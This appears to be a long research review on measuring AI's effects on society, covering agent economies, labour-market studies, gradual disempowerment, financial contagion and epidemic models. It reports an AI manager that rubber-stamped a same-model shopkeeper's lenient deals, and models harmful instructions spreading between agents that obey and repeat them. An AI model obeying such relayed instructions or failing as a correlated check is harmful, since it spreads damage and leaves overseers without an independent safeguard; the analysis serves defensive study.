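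Douglas, who wrote *Gradual Disempowerment* with Kulveit and colleagues, has called on researchers to simulate "entire civilizations" of agents. He wants to know how ideas spread among AI systems, which ones survive, and how well groups of these systems escape bad but fairly stable situations. For instance, a researcher could give 100 agents a slow payment method that each keeps using only because the others do, and see whether they switch together.

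This experiment would study AI, so its agents would not need to behave like people, but they would have to be able to talk to one another, which the Pokhara agents rarely managed. Douglas also asks for tools that make such experiments very easy to run, and thinks just working out which experiments would be useful could take a lot of work.

### Trials with real money

In DX Terminal Pro, an open agent economy that ran for 21 days in early 2026, users gave 3,505 agents real ether, a cryptocurrency, to trade 12 newly created joke currencies. Barton, Constantakis and colleagues (2026) explain in *Operating-Layer Controls for Onchain Language-Model Agents Under Real Capital* that users could change an agent's instructions, pause it or withdraw unspent money, but could not choose its trades. All the agents used the same language model.

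On the third day, 1,544 of the 3,454 active agents bought the same currency within an hour. They could not message one another, but each purchase raised the trading volume and momentum that the next agents saw. Similar rushes had occurred in an earlier version with play money and 36,651 agents. This suggests that such herding carries over from play money to real money, at least in this sort of market.

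Barton and colleagues can't say how much of the herding came from the shared model, the shared prompt or the shared market data, but their later group of traders provides some evidence. Those agents saw a list of the three assets that had gained most, and bought the third-ranked asset 1.75 times as often as the fourth, which was not on the list. Market conditions for the two assets were otherwise about the same, so the list almost certainly caused the difference. If thousands of agents see the same short list, they are likely to crowd into the same few assets.

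The median agent in DX Terminal Pro returned about half of its owner's money, and only 16.2% made a profit. The owners knew the event was experimental, but they lost real money. Each trade carried a 2.3% fee, and joke currencies are a poor investment for anyone. Without a comparison group of people trading the same currencies for themselves, we can't tell how much of the loss the agents caused.

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) kept some of the advantages of copying by running four parallel markets in which agents bought and sold belongings for 69 employees. Everyone knew that one market would decide who actually got what, but nobody knew which one until the end. In two of the markets, each person had an even chance of getting a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, instead of Claude Opus 4.5.

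For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. The median price was $12, so these are large advantages for an individual. But if buyer and seller both switch to Opus, the two effects nearly cancel and the price rises by only 23 cents. As with interference generally, the benefit one person gets from a better agent poorly predicts what happens when everyone has one.

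People with weaker agents did not seem to notice their disadvantage. On a scale where 4 meant a fair deal, they rated their deals 4.06 on average, compared with 4.05 for people with Opus. This matters for gradual disempowerment, because people can't resist a loss they don't notice. But the evidence comes from a week of trading among colleagues with $100 each, and people might look more closely at deals over their salary or rent.

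Running a small business tests agents for longer and exposes them to people who try to trick them. In the second phase of Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), an AI shopkeeper mostly stopped making weekly losses but still fell for many of the staff's tricks. It nearly agreed to buy onions at a price fixed months ahead, a kind of contract that American law has banned since 1958, until an employee warned it. Anthropic had also added an AI manager to make the shop stricter, but the manager approved about eight times as many requests for lenient treatment of customers as it denied. This was probably because it ran on the same model as the shopkeeper and had similar weaknesses, so adding a second agent does not necessarily add an independent check.

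Andon Labs, which helped to run that shop, has since put agents in charge of larger businesses. KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* reports that an agent called Luna received $100,000 and a three-year lease. It hired staff, but made mistakes with their schedules and placed large, unnecessary orders. Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026) describes how human attendants greet customers and restock the shelves. At a café in Stockholm, another agent ordered 120 eggs although there was no stove. According to the company's account, quoted in Willison's *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (2026), the agent then suggested using a high-speed oven, until the staff pointed out that the eggs would probably explode.

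These businesses show how agents treat real employees and customers, which a sealed town can't do. But people correct many of the agents' errors, so the businesses are a poor guide to an economy where nobody has time to check the agents' work. They are also too small to affect wages in their cities. If Luna offers low pay, applicants can work at another shop, but that would be harder if similar agents did the hiring at most shops.

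## What observational data can show about AI's effects on society

Millions of people already use AI at work, so researchers can look for its effects in payroll, tax and survey records. Unlike simulations, these records describe actual society. But nobody randomly assigned AI to some firms and not others, so researchers have to find their own comparison groups.

### Estimating an effect without an experiment

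Economists define an effect as the difference between two potential outcomes. Suppose an insurance company starts using AI and employs 95 clerks a year later. If it would have employed 100 without AI, the effect is five fewer clerks. The company's records show how many clerks it employed, but nobody can observe how many it would have employed without AI, because it can't both adopt AI and not adopt it in the same year.

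Difference-in-differences is a common way to estimate the missing number. It takes the change in a group that got the treatment (A) and subtracts the change in a group that did not (B):

effect = (A after − A before) − (B after − B before)

If the insurer went from 102 clerks to 95 while a similar company without AI went from 102 to 100, the estimated effect of AI is −7 − (−2) = −5 clerks. The method accounts for lasting differences between the companies and for shocks, such as a recession, that affect both equally.

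A difference-in-differences study might compare the change in the number of clerks at a company that adopts AI with the change at one that doesn't. This comparison relies on two assumptions. The first is parallel trends, meaning that without AI the number of clerks would have changed by the same amount at both companies. Researchers can check whether the two moved together in earlier years, but not whether they would have continued to. The second is no interference, meaning that the first company's AI does not affect how many clerks the second one employs.

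The first assumption is easier to defend in a natural experiment, where an outside event determines who gets the treatment, for reasons that have little to do with how they would have fared without it. For example, action by Italy's privacy regulator took ChatGPT offline there for about a month in 2023, so researchers could compare Italian users with users elsewhere.

### The missing-intercept problem

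Interference is especially troublesome in studies of jobs. Suppose an economy has 100 jobs that are exposed to AI, meaning AI can do much of the work, and 100 that are not. Suppose also that only AI changes.

| | Exposed jobs | Other jobs | Difference-in-differences | Change in total jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 100 | 100 | | |
| Some displaced workers move | 90 | 104 | −14 | −3% |
| The whole economy shrinks | 90 | 90 | 0 | −10% |

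In the first case, ten exposed jobs disappear and four of the displaced workers find work in the other group. Comparing the two groups gives −14, although the economy has lost only six jobs. In the second case, the displaced workers spend less, so the other group also loses ten jobs. The comparison gives zero, although a tenth of all jobs are gone.

Economists call this the missing-intercept problem. The name comes from the equation of a straight line:

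change in jobs = a + b × exposure

Exposure is 1 for the exposed group and 0 for the other. The difference between the groups is b, which is −14 in the first case and 0 in the second. The intercept, a, is the change common to both groups, which is +4 in the first case and −10 in the second. In real data, researchers can see how much employment changed in the unexposed group, but they can't tell how much of that change AI caused, because interest rates, trade and migration also affect it.

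Koca, who studies how language models affect wages, notes that workers who leave jobs exposed to AI compete for other jobs, which limits their own losses but can harm people whose jobs are not exposed. Comparing occupations can miss that harm. Comparing regions instead captures job moves within a region, but still misses effects on the whole country, such as a fall in national spending.

### Young workers in exposed jobs

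In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used records from the payroll company ADP on 3.5 to 5 million American employees a month. They ranked occupations by how much of the work a language model could help with and divided them into fifths. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment at the firms in the data rose by about 6% overall and about 4% in the most exposed fifth, with no sign of mass displacement.

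Employment among workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the other three fifths. Their employment in the more exposed occupations was therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the rest (0.89/1.10 ≈ 0.81). Experienced workers showed no comparable gap.

The 19% is a shortfall in exposed jobs relative to other jobs, not the share of young people's jobs lost to AI. Of every 100 young workers in November 2022, about 57 had exposed jobs and 43 had other jobs. By June 2026, exposed jobs had fallen to 51 and other jobs had grown by 10% to 47, for a total of 98. If exposed jobs had also grown by 10%, there would have been 63, and 51 is 19% below that.

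AI may therefore have reduced this group's employment by about 12 jobs, but only if it caused the whole gap and did not affect the other occupations. The loss is smaller if some of the growth in other occupations came from displaced graduates taking jobs there, and larger if AI also slowed growth in those occupations.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their results descriptive rather than causal, and they report several problems, including that trends were not parallel before ChatGPT. Among young workers, the most exposed fifth of occupations gained about 13 percentage points on the least exposed during the pandemic and lost them again by November 2022. A simple reversal of that gain should have stopped there, but the most exposed fifth has since fallen about 17 points further behind.

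Education is harder to rule out. The difference in young workers' employment growth between the most and least exposed fifths is about 18 points, but it shrinks to 9 after an adjustment for the share of graduates in each occupation. If something else has hurt graduates, such as disrupted schooling in the pandemic, the smaller number is the better estimate of AI's effect. But AI may be good at the kind of knowledge that people learn from textbooks, in which case the adjustment removes part of that effect.

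The payroll sample may also be unusual. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths was 13.2 points in the ADP records but only 2.2 in a national survey, which was within the margin of error of zero. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), a summary of their revised study, reports that the discrepancy is concentrated in education, health care and public administration.

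Government records show a similar pattern. *You're (not) Hired* (2026), a US Census Bureau working paper, grouped workers by industry and state. In the 20% of groups most exposed to AI, employment of people aged 22 to 24 fell by 12% over the ten quarters after ChatGPT's release, mainly because firms hired fewer of them.

Swedish registers let researchers compare jobs within the same employer, which removes the effect of any shock that hits all of that employer's jobs equally. Örebro University reports that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in occupations exposed to AI fell by 5.5% relative to less exposed occupations, while employment of people over 50 in the exposed occupations rose by 1%.

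Remote work is a rival explanation for the fall in early-career hiring, because many jobs that people can do from home are also exposed to AI. Lambert and Schindler examined 243 million matches between workers and employers in Britain, the United States, Canada and Australia. They found that the fall was more closely linked to remote work than to AI, according to the University of Warwick's *New research shows that remote work, not AI, is linked to declining early-career hiring*.

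Brynjolfsson and colleagues tried the same method on the payroll records, and AI exposure still predicted a fall in the junior share of new hires. They suspect the results differ because Lambert and Schindler used online professional profiles and job advertisements rather than payroll records. The results may also differ because Lambert and Schindler identified junior workers by role, while Brynjolfsson and colleagues identified them by age.

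### Fewer hires without fewer jobs

*Generative AI* (Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Banque de France, followed people aged 21 to 29 in France as they started and left permanent jobs. Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* reports that from November 2022 to March 2026, hires fell by 28% in the occupations most exposed to generative AI and by 7.5% in the least exposed, but departures also fell, by 23% and 6% respectively.

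Hiring can fall sharply with little change in the number of jobs if departures fall too. Suppose an occupation has 1,000 young workers, and 200 join and 200 leave each year. If hires fall by 28% and departures by 23%, 144 join and 154 leave. The 56 fewer openings hurt people looking for a first job, but the occupation shrinks by only ten people, or 1%. Some of the missing hires may be replacements that firms no longer needed because fewer people left.

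Bergeaud and colleagues also found that total employment at firms reporting intensive AI use did not differ significantly from employment at other firms.

Canadian results are weaker still. Mehdi and Frenette (2026), in *Canadian employment trends in the era of generative artificial intelligence*, found that employment generally grew from November 2022 to December 2025, both in occupations exposed to AI and in those that were not. They could not separate AI's effects from those of the pandemic recovery, rapid population change and trade tensions with the United States.

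A later Statistics Canada study of hiring reached much the same view, judging by the headline of MoneySense's *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring*. Head Topics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (November 2026) reports that youth hiring also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI. This looks a little like the second case in the table, where both groups shrink and the comparison finds nothing. A weak job market is a much more likely explanation than AI depressing the whole economy this early, but comparing occupations can't show which is right.

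### Adopters and non-adopters in Denmark

The studies of occupations measure what AI could do in a job, which may differ from what people use it for. In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) measured use directly by surveying 25,000 workers at 7,000 Danish workplaces in late 2024, in 11 highly exposed occupations such as accounting, journalism and software development. They linked the answers to official records of pay and hours, and used difference-in-differences to compare people and workplaces that had adopted chatbots with those that had not.

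Two years after ChatGPT's release, chatbots had no detectable effect on earnings or recorded hours, and the estimates rule out average effects larger than 2%. Humlum and Vestergaard found a decline in early-career employment in exposed occupations, similar to the American one, but workplaces that encouraged chatbot use did not cut young workers' jobs more than other workplaces did.

Comparisons between occupations thus tend to find harm to young workers, whereas the French and Danish comparisons between firms do not. Timing may explain part of the difference, since the Danish records end in December 2024 and the gap measured by Brynjolfsson and colleagues widened from 15% to 19% between July 2025 and June 2026.

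Another possibility is that something other than AI has hurt exposed occupations at adopting and non-adopting firms alike. This is the simplest explanation for Denmark, because AI's effects should appear first where employers promote it most. It fits the American data less well, because young workers' employment there fell mainly in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks, not in those where they use it mostly as an aid.

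Workers in the non-adopting workplaces also used AI. Where employers did nothing to promote chatbots, about 40% of workers had used one at work and 7% used one daily. Where employers encouraged use and supplied tools and training, the figures were 93% and 28%. Comparing these workplaces therefore measures the effect of using more AI, and will understate the effect of using AI at all.

Competition between firms can make AI's effect on jobs look better or worse than it is. Suppose two rival firms have 50 clerks each. One adopts AI and needs fewer clerks per customer, but it wins so many customers from the other that it still employs 50. The other shrinks to 40. Comparing the two would suggest that AI added ten jobs, when the market has lost ten. *How Different Uses of AI Shape Labor Demand* (Aghion, Bunel and colleagues, 2025) reports that French firms' employment and sales rose after they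 adopted AI. Findings like this are hard to interpret because some of the growth may have come from rivals.

### From faster tasks to more output

AI can speed up a task much more than it increases output. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised programmers' coding activity by up to 180%, but software releases rose by only 30%, and downloads did not rise to match (described in MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*).

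The first of these gaps could arise because coding is only part of the work in a release. Suppose it takes 36% of the time, and design, testing and approval take the rest. If AI makes coding 2.8 times as fast and nothing else changes, the total time falls to 0.64 + 0.36/2.8 = 0.77 of what it was, so the team can make about 30% more releases. Even if coding took no time, the team could make only 56% more.

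If people install roughly the same number of programs as before, a developer who uses AI to release more programs can gain downloads only by taking them from other developers. A study of individual developers might then find that AI increases their downloads even if total downloads stay the same.

Danish workers seem to have absorbed AI in a similar way. Among chatbot users, 85% said they spent the time they saved on other tasks. Some took on new work that the chatbots created, such as checking chatbot output. Chatbot users were also more likely to change occupation, and the earnings of those who did grew 12 percentage points faster than those of other employed workers. Too few people made this change to raise average earnings, and some may have taken jobs that would otherwise have gone to other people.

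Experiments that time people on single tasks, and benchmarks that score models on them, are a poor basis for predicting wages or employment because they leave out the parts of the job that AI doesn't speed up and the way customers respond.

### Where researchers did find a comparison group

Assad and colleagues had much better evidence on German petrol prices. German stations must report price changes to a central database, so the researchers could follow each station's prices closely. The country has many small local markets, and stations adopted pricing software at different times. Besides the headquarters decisions, the researchers could use stations without local rivals as a check. If the software raised margins simply by predicting demand better, it should have raised them at those stations too.

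Assad and colleagues also compared whole local markets, so the effect they measured includes each station's reaction to its rivals. The higher margins cost real drivers money, unlike the cartels among simulated vending machines.

Facebook's early growth provided another natural experiment, because the site opened to American colleges one after another from 2004. *Social Media and Mental Health* (Braghieri, Levy and Makarin, 2022) compared survey answers from students at colleges that already had Facebook with answers from students at colleges that didn't have it yet. Facebook's arrival worsened an index of mental health by about 0.085 standard deviations. Students joined at the same time as their friends, so the estimate includes the effects of other people's use as well as their own.

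For *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues (2020) paid randomly chosen users to deactivate Facebook for the four weeks before the 2018 American elections. These users became slightly happier and less politically polarised, but knew less about the news. Random assignment makes the experiment excellent evidence about one person leaving Facebook, but weaker evidence about a society without it, because the participants' friends were still using Facebook.

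What people choose individually can differ a lot from what they would choose for their whole group. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, Bursztyn and colleagues (2023) found that American students who used TikTok wanted about $59 on average to give it up for four weeks while other students kept it. But they would have paid about $28 on average to have everyone at their college, including them, give it up. Their individual choices alone would suggest that TikTok makes them better off, yet many of them would prefer that nobody had it.

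AI could present people with the same kind of choice. A worker may be better off with an AI assistant as long as colleagues have one, but still prefer an office where nobody does. ChatGPT's release left researchers with few groups without access to compare, because it reached most of the world at the same time. Staggered adoption of AI by hospitals, courts or tax offices would be more useful, if researchers record the adoption dates and measure the outcome before adoption.

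### Measuring disempowerment

Employment is only an indirect measure of human influence. *Who's in Charge?* looked for more direct signs of disempowerment in 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude. An automated system rated each conversation for three risks: that the user would come to believe something false, let Claude make their moral judgments, or hand over actions that ought to reflect their own values. An example of the third is a user who has Claude write every message to a romantic partner and sends each one word for word.

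Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe risk of distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than one conversation in 1,000. About one in 300 showed signs that the user was severely vulnerable, which may make disempowerment more likely. Even low rates can affect many people. If each of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users had one conversation a week, a rate of one in 1,000 would mean 800,000 such conversations a week, though Claude's rates may not apply to ChatGPT.

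These are rates of potential disempowerment, because a transcript seldom shows what the person did next. In the few cases where it did, some users had sent messages that Claude drafted and later regretted them, with comments such as "it wasn't me". The study also has no comparison group. Someone who asks Claude to judge a partner's character might otherwise have asked an opinionated friend, and we don't know which would have left them thinking more clearly.

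Among conversations that users chose to rate, moderate and severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. The cause may be a change in the models, in who gives ratings, or in how much those people trust AI, and the study does not determine which. Users rated the conversations with moderate or severe cases more positively than average. A company that trained its models on such ratings could therefore make the problem worse, and surveys of user satisfaction would probably not detect it.

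Douglas and Duvenaud helped write both the study and *Gradual Disempowerment*, and the study suggests how the two subjects might connect. Teams of people and AI may outcompete people working alone, even if the teams' work reflects human values less well. But a society could also lose influence without any worrying conversations. A worker may be well informed and act on her own values, yet have no bargaining power because her employer no longer needs her.

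### Indicators and historical parallels

Douglas has called for indicators of gradual disempowerment, and says developing them is the project he most wishes he had time for. He asks which features of the world to track, how to combine them, and how to account for important features that are hard to measure. In an interview with Rob Wiblin (2025), Duvenaud mentions an early effort to build a Gradual Disempowerment Index, which would track how much agency people are losing.

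Possible indicators include the share of national income that goes to wages, the share of tax revenue that comes from workers, and how often governments change course after protests or elections. Each could move for reasons unrelated to AI. For instance, the wage share might fall because rents rise, and protests might become less effective because a new government is harsher.

Douglas also warns that people may improve an indicator without fixing the problem. A government that has promised to protect the wage share could pay people to do pointless work, which would keep the share up without making anyone's labour more necessary. Governments may also be reluctant to publish evidence that their citizens are losing influence.

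Researchers could test an indicator on historical cases. Douglas suggests studying company rule in India, Japan around the Meiji Restoration of 1868, and the mostly bloodless decline of the British aristocracy. Duvenaud finds the aristocrats' decline puzzling because they had wealth and political connections and could see industry growing around them, yet they mostly missed out on the new wealth. As he understands it, they ended up slightly poorer while the country became much richer. Researchers could check whether the landowners could have foreseen this from any figure available in, say, 1830.

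Researchers would also need cases in which a group kept its influence. If they study only famous losses of power, they may find that a falling share of income always came first, but not learn how often a group's share fell without the group losing influence. Norway, which is also on Douglas's list, is a useful case. Its government receives a lot of oil money but still answers to its citizens, unlike many of the oil states that Kulveit and colleagues compare a government funded by AI to. Norway was already a democracy when it found oil, which suggests that the order of events matters, but a single country can't establish that.

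All these parallels are limited because history has no example of people becoming unnecessary to the economy altogether. In each case, people lost power to other people who still needed workers. The factory owners who displaced the aristocracy needed them, and so did the modernising government that ended the samurai's privileges in Japan.

Duvenaud also describes plans to train language models only on text written before a certain date, such as 1950, and test how well they predict what happened next. This could show which forecasting methods deserve trust. But a method that predicted the spread of television or the fall of communism might still fail to predict AI's effects, for the same reason.

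### Why a slow, worldwide change leaves no comparison group

Gradual disempowerment would lack most of what made the petrol study possible. One obstacle is that it would be slow, and small differences in trend add up over time. Suppose two groups of countries drift apart by half a percentage point a year for reasons unrelated to AI. This would add an error of about 0.1 points to a three-month study, but 10 points to a 20-year study, which could easily be larger than the effect of AI.

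The change would also be worldwide. A country that kept AI out would still trade with countries that had adopted it and defend itself against them. Whether it became poor or prospered by selling food and raw materials to automated economies, the outcome would be evidence of how a country fares without AI in a world full of it, not of what a world without AI would be like. Economists can estimate the effect of a widespread shock by comparing affected groups with one that escaped it, but AI would affect every group.

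If the loss of influence were permanent, researchers also couldn't study it by removing its cause, as Allcott and colleagues did when they switched off people's Facebook accounts to see what changed. People who had lost control of their institutions could not switch off the AI that runs them, and even if they could, the old skills and jobs might not come back.

Researchers can still find comparisons for parts of the process. Suppose some cities let AI decide welfare claims several years before others do. A study could test whether officials in the early cities become less likely to reverse a decision after a complaint, and whether residents then complain less. Covering the economy, culture and the state would take many such studies, and none of them would measure how a change in one affects the others.

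## What finance and epidemiology offer for measuring systemic risk

Economists and epidemiologists have developed ways to estimate how bank failures and diseases spread, even though they can't bankrupt a bank or release a virus to find out. They mainly collect data on individual banks or patients and on the links between them. Researchers could apply the same methods to AI agents that pass failures to one another or all fail at once.

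### How one default causes another

Eisenberg and Noe (2001), in *Systemic Risk in Financial Systems*, showed how to settle the debts of a group of firms when some of them can't pay in full. In their model, a firm never pays more than it has, and its owners get nothing until it has paid its debts. A firm that falls short divides what it has among its creditors in proportion to what it owes them. Each firm therefore pays

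payment = min(what it owes, what it has + what other firms pay it)

Suppose firm A owes B 100 but has only 60. B owes C 100 and has 20 besides the money due from A. If A paid in full, B could pay C and keep 20. But A pays only 60, so B has 80 and pays all of it to C. C loses 20 although it never dealt with A. If C owes D 100 and has 30 of its own, it can still pay D in full, and the losses stop at C.

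Real debts often form loops. If C also owes money to A, then what A can pay depends on C, which depends on B, which depends on A. Eisenberg and Noe proved that there is always a set of payments consistent with all the debts and that, under mild conditions, there is only one. An algorithm can find it by starting with every firm paying in full, identifying the firms that can't, recalculating all payments with those firms in default, and repeating until no more firms fail. With n firms, this takes at most n rounds, according to *A Dynamic Default Contagion Model* (2019).

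*Network models of financial systemic risk* (2017) points out that the model ignores differences in when debts fall due and in which creditors get paid first. The model also passes losses on without adding to them. A was 40 short, and the owners of B and C lost 20 each, for the same total of 40.

Real bankruptcies destroy value through legal fees and hurried sales. If bankruptcy destroys 10% of a failed firm's assets, A pays only 54. B then has 74 and pays 66.60, which leaves C with 96.60. C, which would have survived without these losses, fails too.

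### Networks that absorb small losses and spread large ones

Economists disagreed for years about whether banks are safer when they lend to many other banks. Lending widely divides a loss among more creditors, but it also exposes more banks to that loss. *Systemic Risk and Stability in Financial Networks* (Acemoglu, Ozdaglar and Tahbaz-Salehi, 2015) showed that the answer depends on the size of the loss.

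An invented example with ten banks shows why. Each bank owes a total of 90 to the other banks and is owed 90 by them. Bank A gets into trouble, and each of the other nine can lose up to 6 before it fails. The table shows how many of the other banks fail.

| Who lends to whom | A repays half its debt | A repays nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Each bank lends to one other, in a ring | 7 | 9 |
| Two separate groups of five lend only within the group | 4 | 4 |
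| Every bank lends equally to all the others | 0 | 9 |

In a network of ten banks where every bank lends to every other, if bank A repays half of what it owes, each of its nine creditors loses 5 and survives, but if A repays nothing, each loses 10 and fails. If the banks are instead split into two separate groups, the four that lent to A fail whether it repays half or nothing, while the five in the other group lose nothing. More of the loss also falls on the failed banks' depositors than in the fully connected network. Andrew Haldane of the Bank of England had earlier described densely connected networks as "robust-yet-fragile", and Acemoglu and colleagues' results support this description.

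If networks of AI agents work similarly, which we don't know, a long record of harmless small faults is weak evidence that a larger one would be harmless too. Acemoglu and colleagues contrast debts, where a bank pays in full until it suddenly can't, with supply links between industries, where disruption passes on roughly in proportion. With supply links, the risk depends on how unevenly the industries are connected, not on how dense the network is. An agent that stops working when its budget runs out resembles a bank, while one that passes on a slightly wrong figure is more like a supplier. Researchers would have to find out which kind of link is common before they could say whether connecting more agents is dangerous.

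### Losses through shared holdings

Firms can also harm one another without owing each other anything. Suppose a fund buys bonds worth 100 with 10 of its own money and 90 of borrowed money. Its lenders let it hold bonds worth at most ten times its own money. If the bonds fall by 2%, they are worth 98 and the fund's own money shrinks to 8. It may now hold only 80, so it has to sell 18 worth of bonds. If many funds hold the same bonds, they all sell, the price falls further and they have to sell again.

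Before 2008, most studies of lending networks found little danger of contagion. They left out some of the main ways losses spread in the crisis that followed. Many banks and funds had bought similar mortgage securities, so they lost money together and forced prices down by selling. Lenders also refused to renew short-term loans to firms that had not missed a payment.

The data was a problem too. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) notes that new financial products had given firms a reason and a way to underrate and hide their risks. Even a perfect model of contagion would have produced wrong results if it relied on the firms' own figures.

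### Stress tests of one bank and of a whole system

In an ordinary stress test, a regulator describes a very bad year and a bank calculates whether it would survive. This resembles evaluating a single AI model and has a similar weakness. It mostly leaves out how other firms would react. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* warns that the collective behaviour of firms can endanger the financial system even when each firm manages its own risks well.

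The Bank of England (2024) tried to include those reactions in what it calls the world's first system-wide exercise. About 50 firms took part, including banks, insurers, pension schemes and hedge funds. Over the scenario's ten working days, a geopolitical crisis caused government and company bonds to fall sharply, and a hedge fund defaulted. The firms used their own models to work out how they would respond.

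After the first round, the Bank combined and compared the answers. It estimated that insurers, funds and other non-banks would have to meet about £94 billion in margin calls, which are demands for collateral from firms whose positions have lost value. Many of these non-banks expected to borrow more cash against their government bonds, but the banks generally did not intend to lend more at the start of the crisis, and some might not have renewed existing loans. The Bank would not have found this mismatch by testing any one firm alone.

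For the second round, the Bank told the firms what it had found and made the scenario worse to reflect their combined responses. The firms then reconsidered their plans. The government bond market held up, though banks would soon have become unwilling to buy more if sales had increased. Firms wanted to sell corporate bonds much faster than anyone wanted to buy them, so that market did not hold up.

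The exercise used real balance sheets and the people who manage them, so it is more convincing than a simulation with invented traders. But firms reported what they would do, and they might act differently in a real panic. The results also depend on the firms' positions on 31 October 2023, when hedge funds were net lenders in the market for loans against government bonds. Hedge funds became large borrowers during 2024. The Bank therefore treats the results as a guide to how firms affect one another, not as a forecast. The exercise covered ten days of trading and took about 17 months from launch to final report.

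### The reproduction number

Epidemiologists describe how easily a disease spreads by its reproduction number, R, the average number of people whom one infected person infects. A simple version is

R = contacts per day × chance of infection per contact × days infectious × share of people who can catch it

If an infected person meets ten people a day for five days, has a 6% chance of infecting each, and nobody is immune, R is 10 × 0.06 × 5 × 1 = 3. The number of new cases grows when R is above 1 and shrinks when it is below 1.

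Harmful instructions could spread between AI agents in a similar way. An agent might read a message containing one, obey it and repeat it to other agents. Suppose each affected agent would pass the instruction to three others if all agents had the flaw that makes them obey. If only 30% of agents have the flaw, R is 3 × 0.3 = 0.9 and the outbreak dies out after reaching about ten agents on average. If all agents have it, R is 3, and the tenth round of transmission alone could reach about 59,000 agents. The outbreak can keep growing once more than a third of agents have the flaw.

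The formula also suggests several defences. Platforms could limit how many messages an agent sends, filter out suspicious instructions or shut down affected agents sooner. Companies could use a wider variety of models, provided the models have different flaws.

But an average can hide a dangerous cluster. Suppose the 30% of agents with the flaw mostly belong to one company and send 80% of their messages to one another. Within this group, R is 3 × 0.8 = 2.4, so the instruction spreads quickly there even though most agents overall are immune.

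Many agents can also fail together without infecting one another. *Agents of change* (Breeden, 2026), a speech by a deputy governor of the Bank of England, mentions the faulty software update from the security company CrowdStrike that disrupted many organisations in 2024. The affected computers failed because they had all received the same update, much as wedding guests might all get food poisoning from the same dish. R isn't useful for measuring such failures, because their size depends on how many agents have the fault and encounter its trigger.

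### Do different models share the same flaws?

If each flaw affected only one company's model, we could use market shares to work out how many agents have it. With five companies that each supply 20% of agents, R in the example would be at most 0.6, as long as agents mix evenly. If all five models share the flaw, R is 3, and buying from several companies gives no protection.

Models from different companies seem to make similar mistakes. Gradient Institute's *Scaling Sameness* cites a study of more than 350 language models. When two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Two models choosing at random among three wrong answers would agree a third of the time. The similarity was strongest among the largest and most accurate models, which companies are probably most likely to use for important work.

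The 60% figure covers only cases in which both models were wrong, and it comes from test questions rather than harmful instructions. It doesn't measure the share of agents with a given flaw. Suppose one agent checks another's work and each makes mistakes in 10% of cases. Both go wrong in 1% of cases if their mistakes are independent, but in 10% if they always go wrong together, in which case the second agent adds no protection. The 60% figure is compatible with either scenario.

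Kroll and colleagues criticise engineers who estimate the chance of a disaster by multiplying component failure rates, then dismiss the risk because the result is tiny. The checking example shows how far off such an estimate could be. Researchers can measure joint failures more directly by giving many models the same inputs and recording which models fail on the same ones. Ordinary single-model tests are enough if researchers publish the results for each input instead of one overall score.

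### What surveillance can and cannot detect

To estimate R during an outbreak, epidemiologists need surveillance, the regular collection of case reports. Suppose three successive rounds of infection produce 1,000, 1,300 and 1,690 new cases. Each round is 1.3 times as large as the one before, so R is about 1.3. If doctors report a tenth of the cases in every round, the counts are 100, 130 and 169, and the estimate is the same. But if doctors become more alert and report a fifth of the cases in the second round, the count rises from 100 to 260, and R appears to be 2.6.

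Databases of AI incidents are prone to the same error. Reports may increase because agents cause more harm, because companies use more agents or because journalists pay more attention. To tell these causes apart, researchers would need to know how many agents are running and roughly what share of incidents people report.

Surveillance also requires agreement about what counts as a case. Mengesha's *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* describes two international systems that AI governance could learn from. The International Health Regulations require countries to report certain health threats within a fixed time, and the International Atomic Energy Agency has a standard vocabulary for classifying nuclear incidents. AI harms are harder to classify because they may build up slowly in vulnerable people, or begin as a computer failure and turn into a biological safety problem.

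Mengesha proposes a registry in which AI developers, cloud companies and public agencies would record in advance how they would respond to various scenarios. The organiser could then look for gaps and conflicts between the plans, as the Bank of England did with its 50 firms. The registry could be useful even before anyone agrees on how to count incidents, but companies may promise responses they would not carry out. Mengesha suggests making them post bonds, which they would lose if they failed to act.

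### The dispute over CovidSim

Governments sometimes have to act on a model's results before anyone can check them. In March 2020, Ferguson and colleagues at Imperial College London used a simulation, now known as CovidSim, to project about 510,000 Covid-19 deaths in Great Britain if neither the government nor the public did anything to slow the virus. The projection added to the pressure for a lockdown, which the government announced a week later.

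When Imperial released a tidied version of the code, software engineers criticised it as old and hard to test. They also found that two runs with identical settings could give different results. Defenders replied that the researchers averaged over many runs, so small differences between them hardly mattered. Stephen Eglen of Cambridge University later reran the simulation and got results close to the published ones.

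This answered the charge that nobody could reproduce the results, but a reproducible model can still be wrong. *The impact of uncertainty on predictions of the CovidSim epidemiological code* (Edeling et al., 2021) examined how much the results depended on the model's inputs. CovidSim has more than 940 parameters, and the results were most sensitive to 19 of them. The model magnified uncertainty about these inputs by up to 300%. It also matched the observed data poorly, so the paper concluded that researchers need to examine the model's structure and assumed scenario as well as its parameters.

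A small error in estimating R, the average number of people each case infects, can produce a large error in an epidemic forecast because each round of infection multiplies the last. Raising R by 8%, from 2.4 to 2.6, more than doubles the number of new cases that one case leads to in the tenth round, from about 6,300 to about 14,100.

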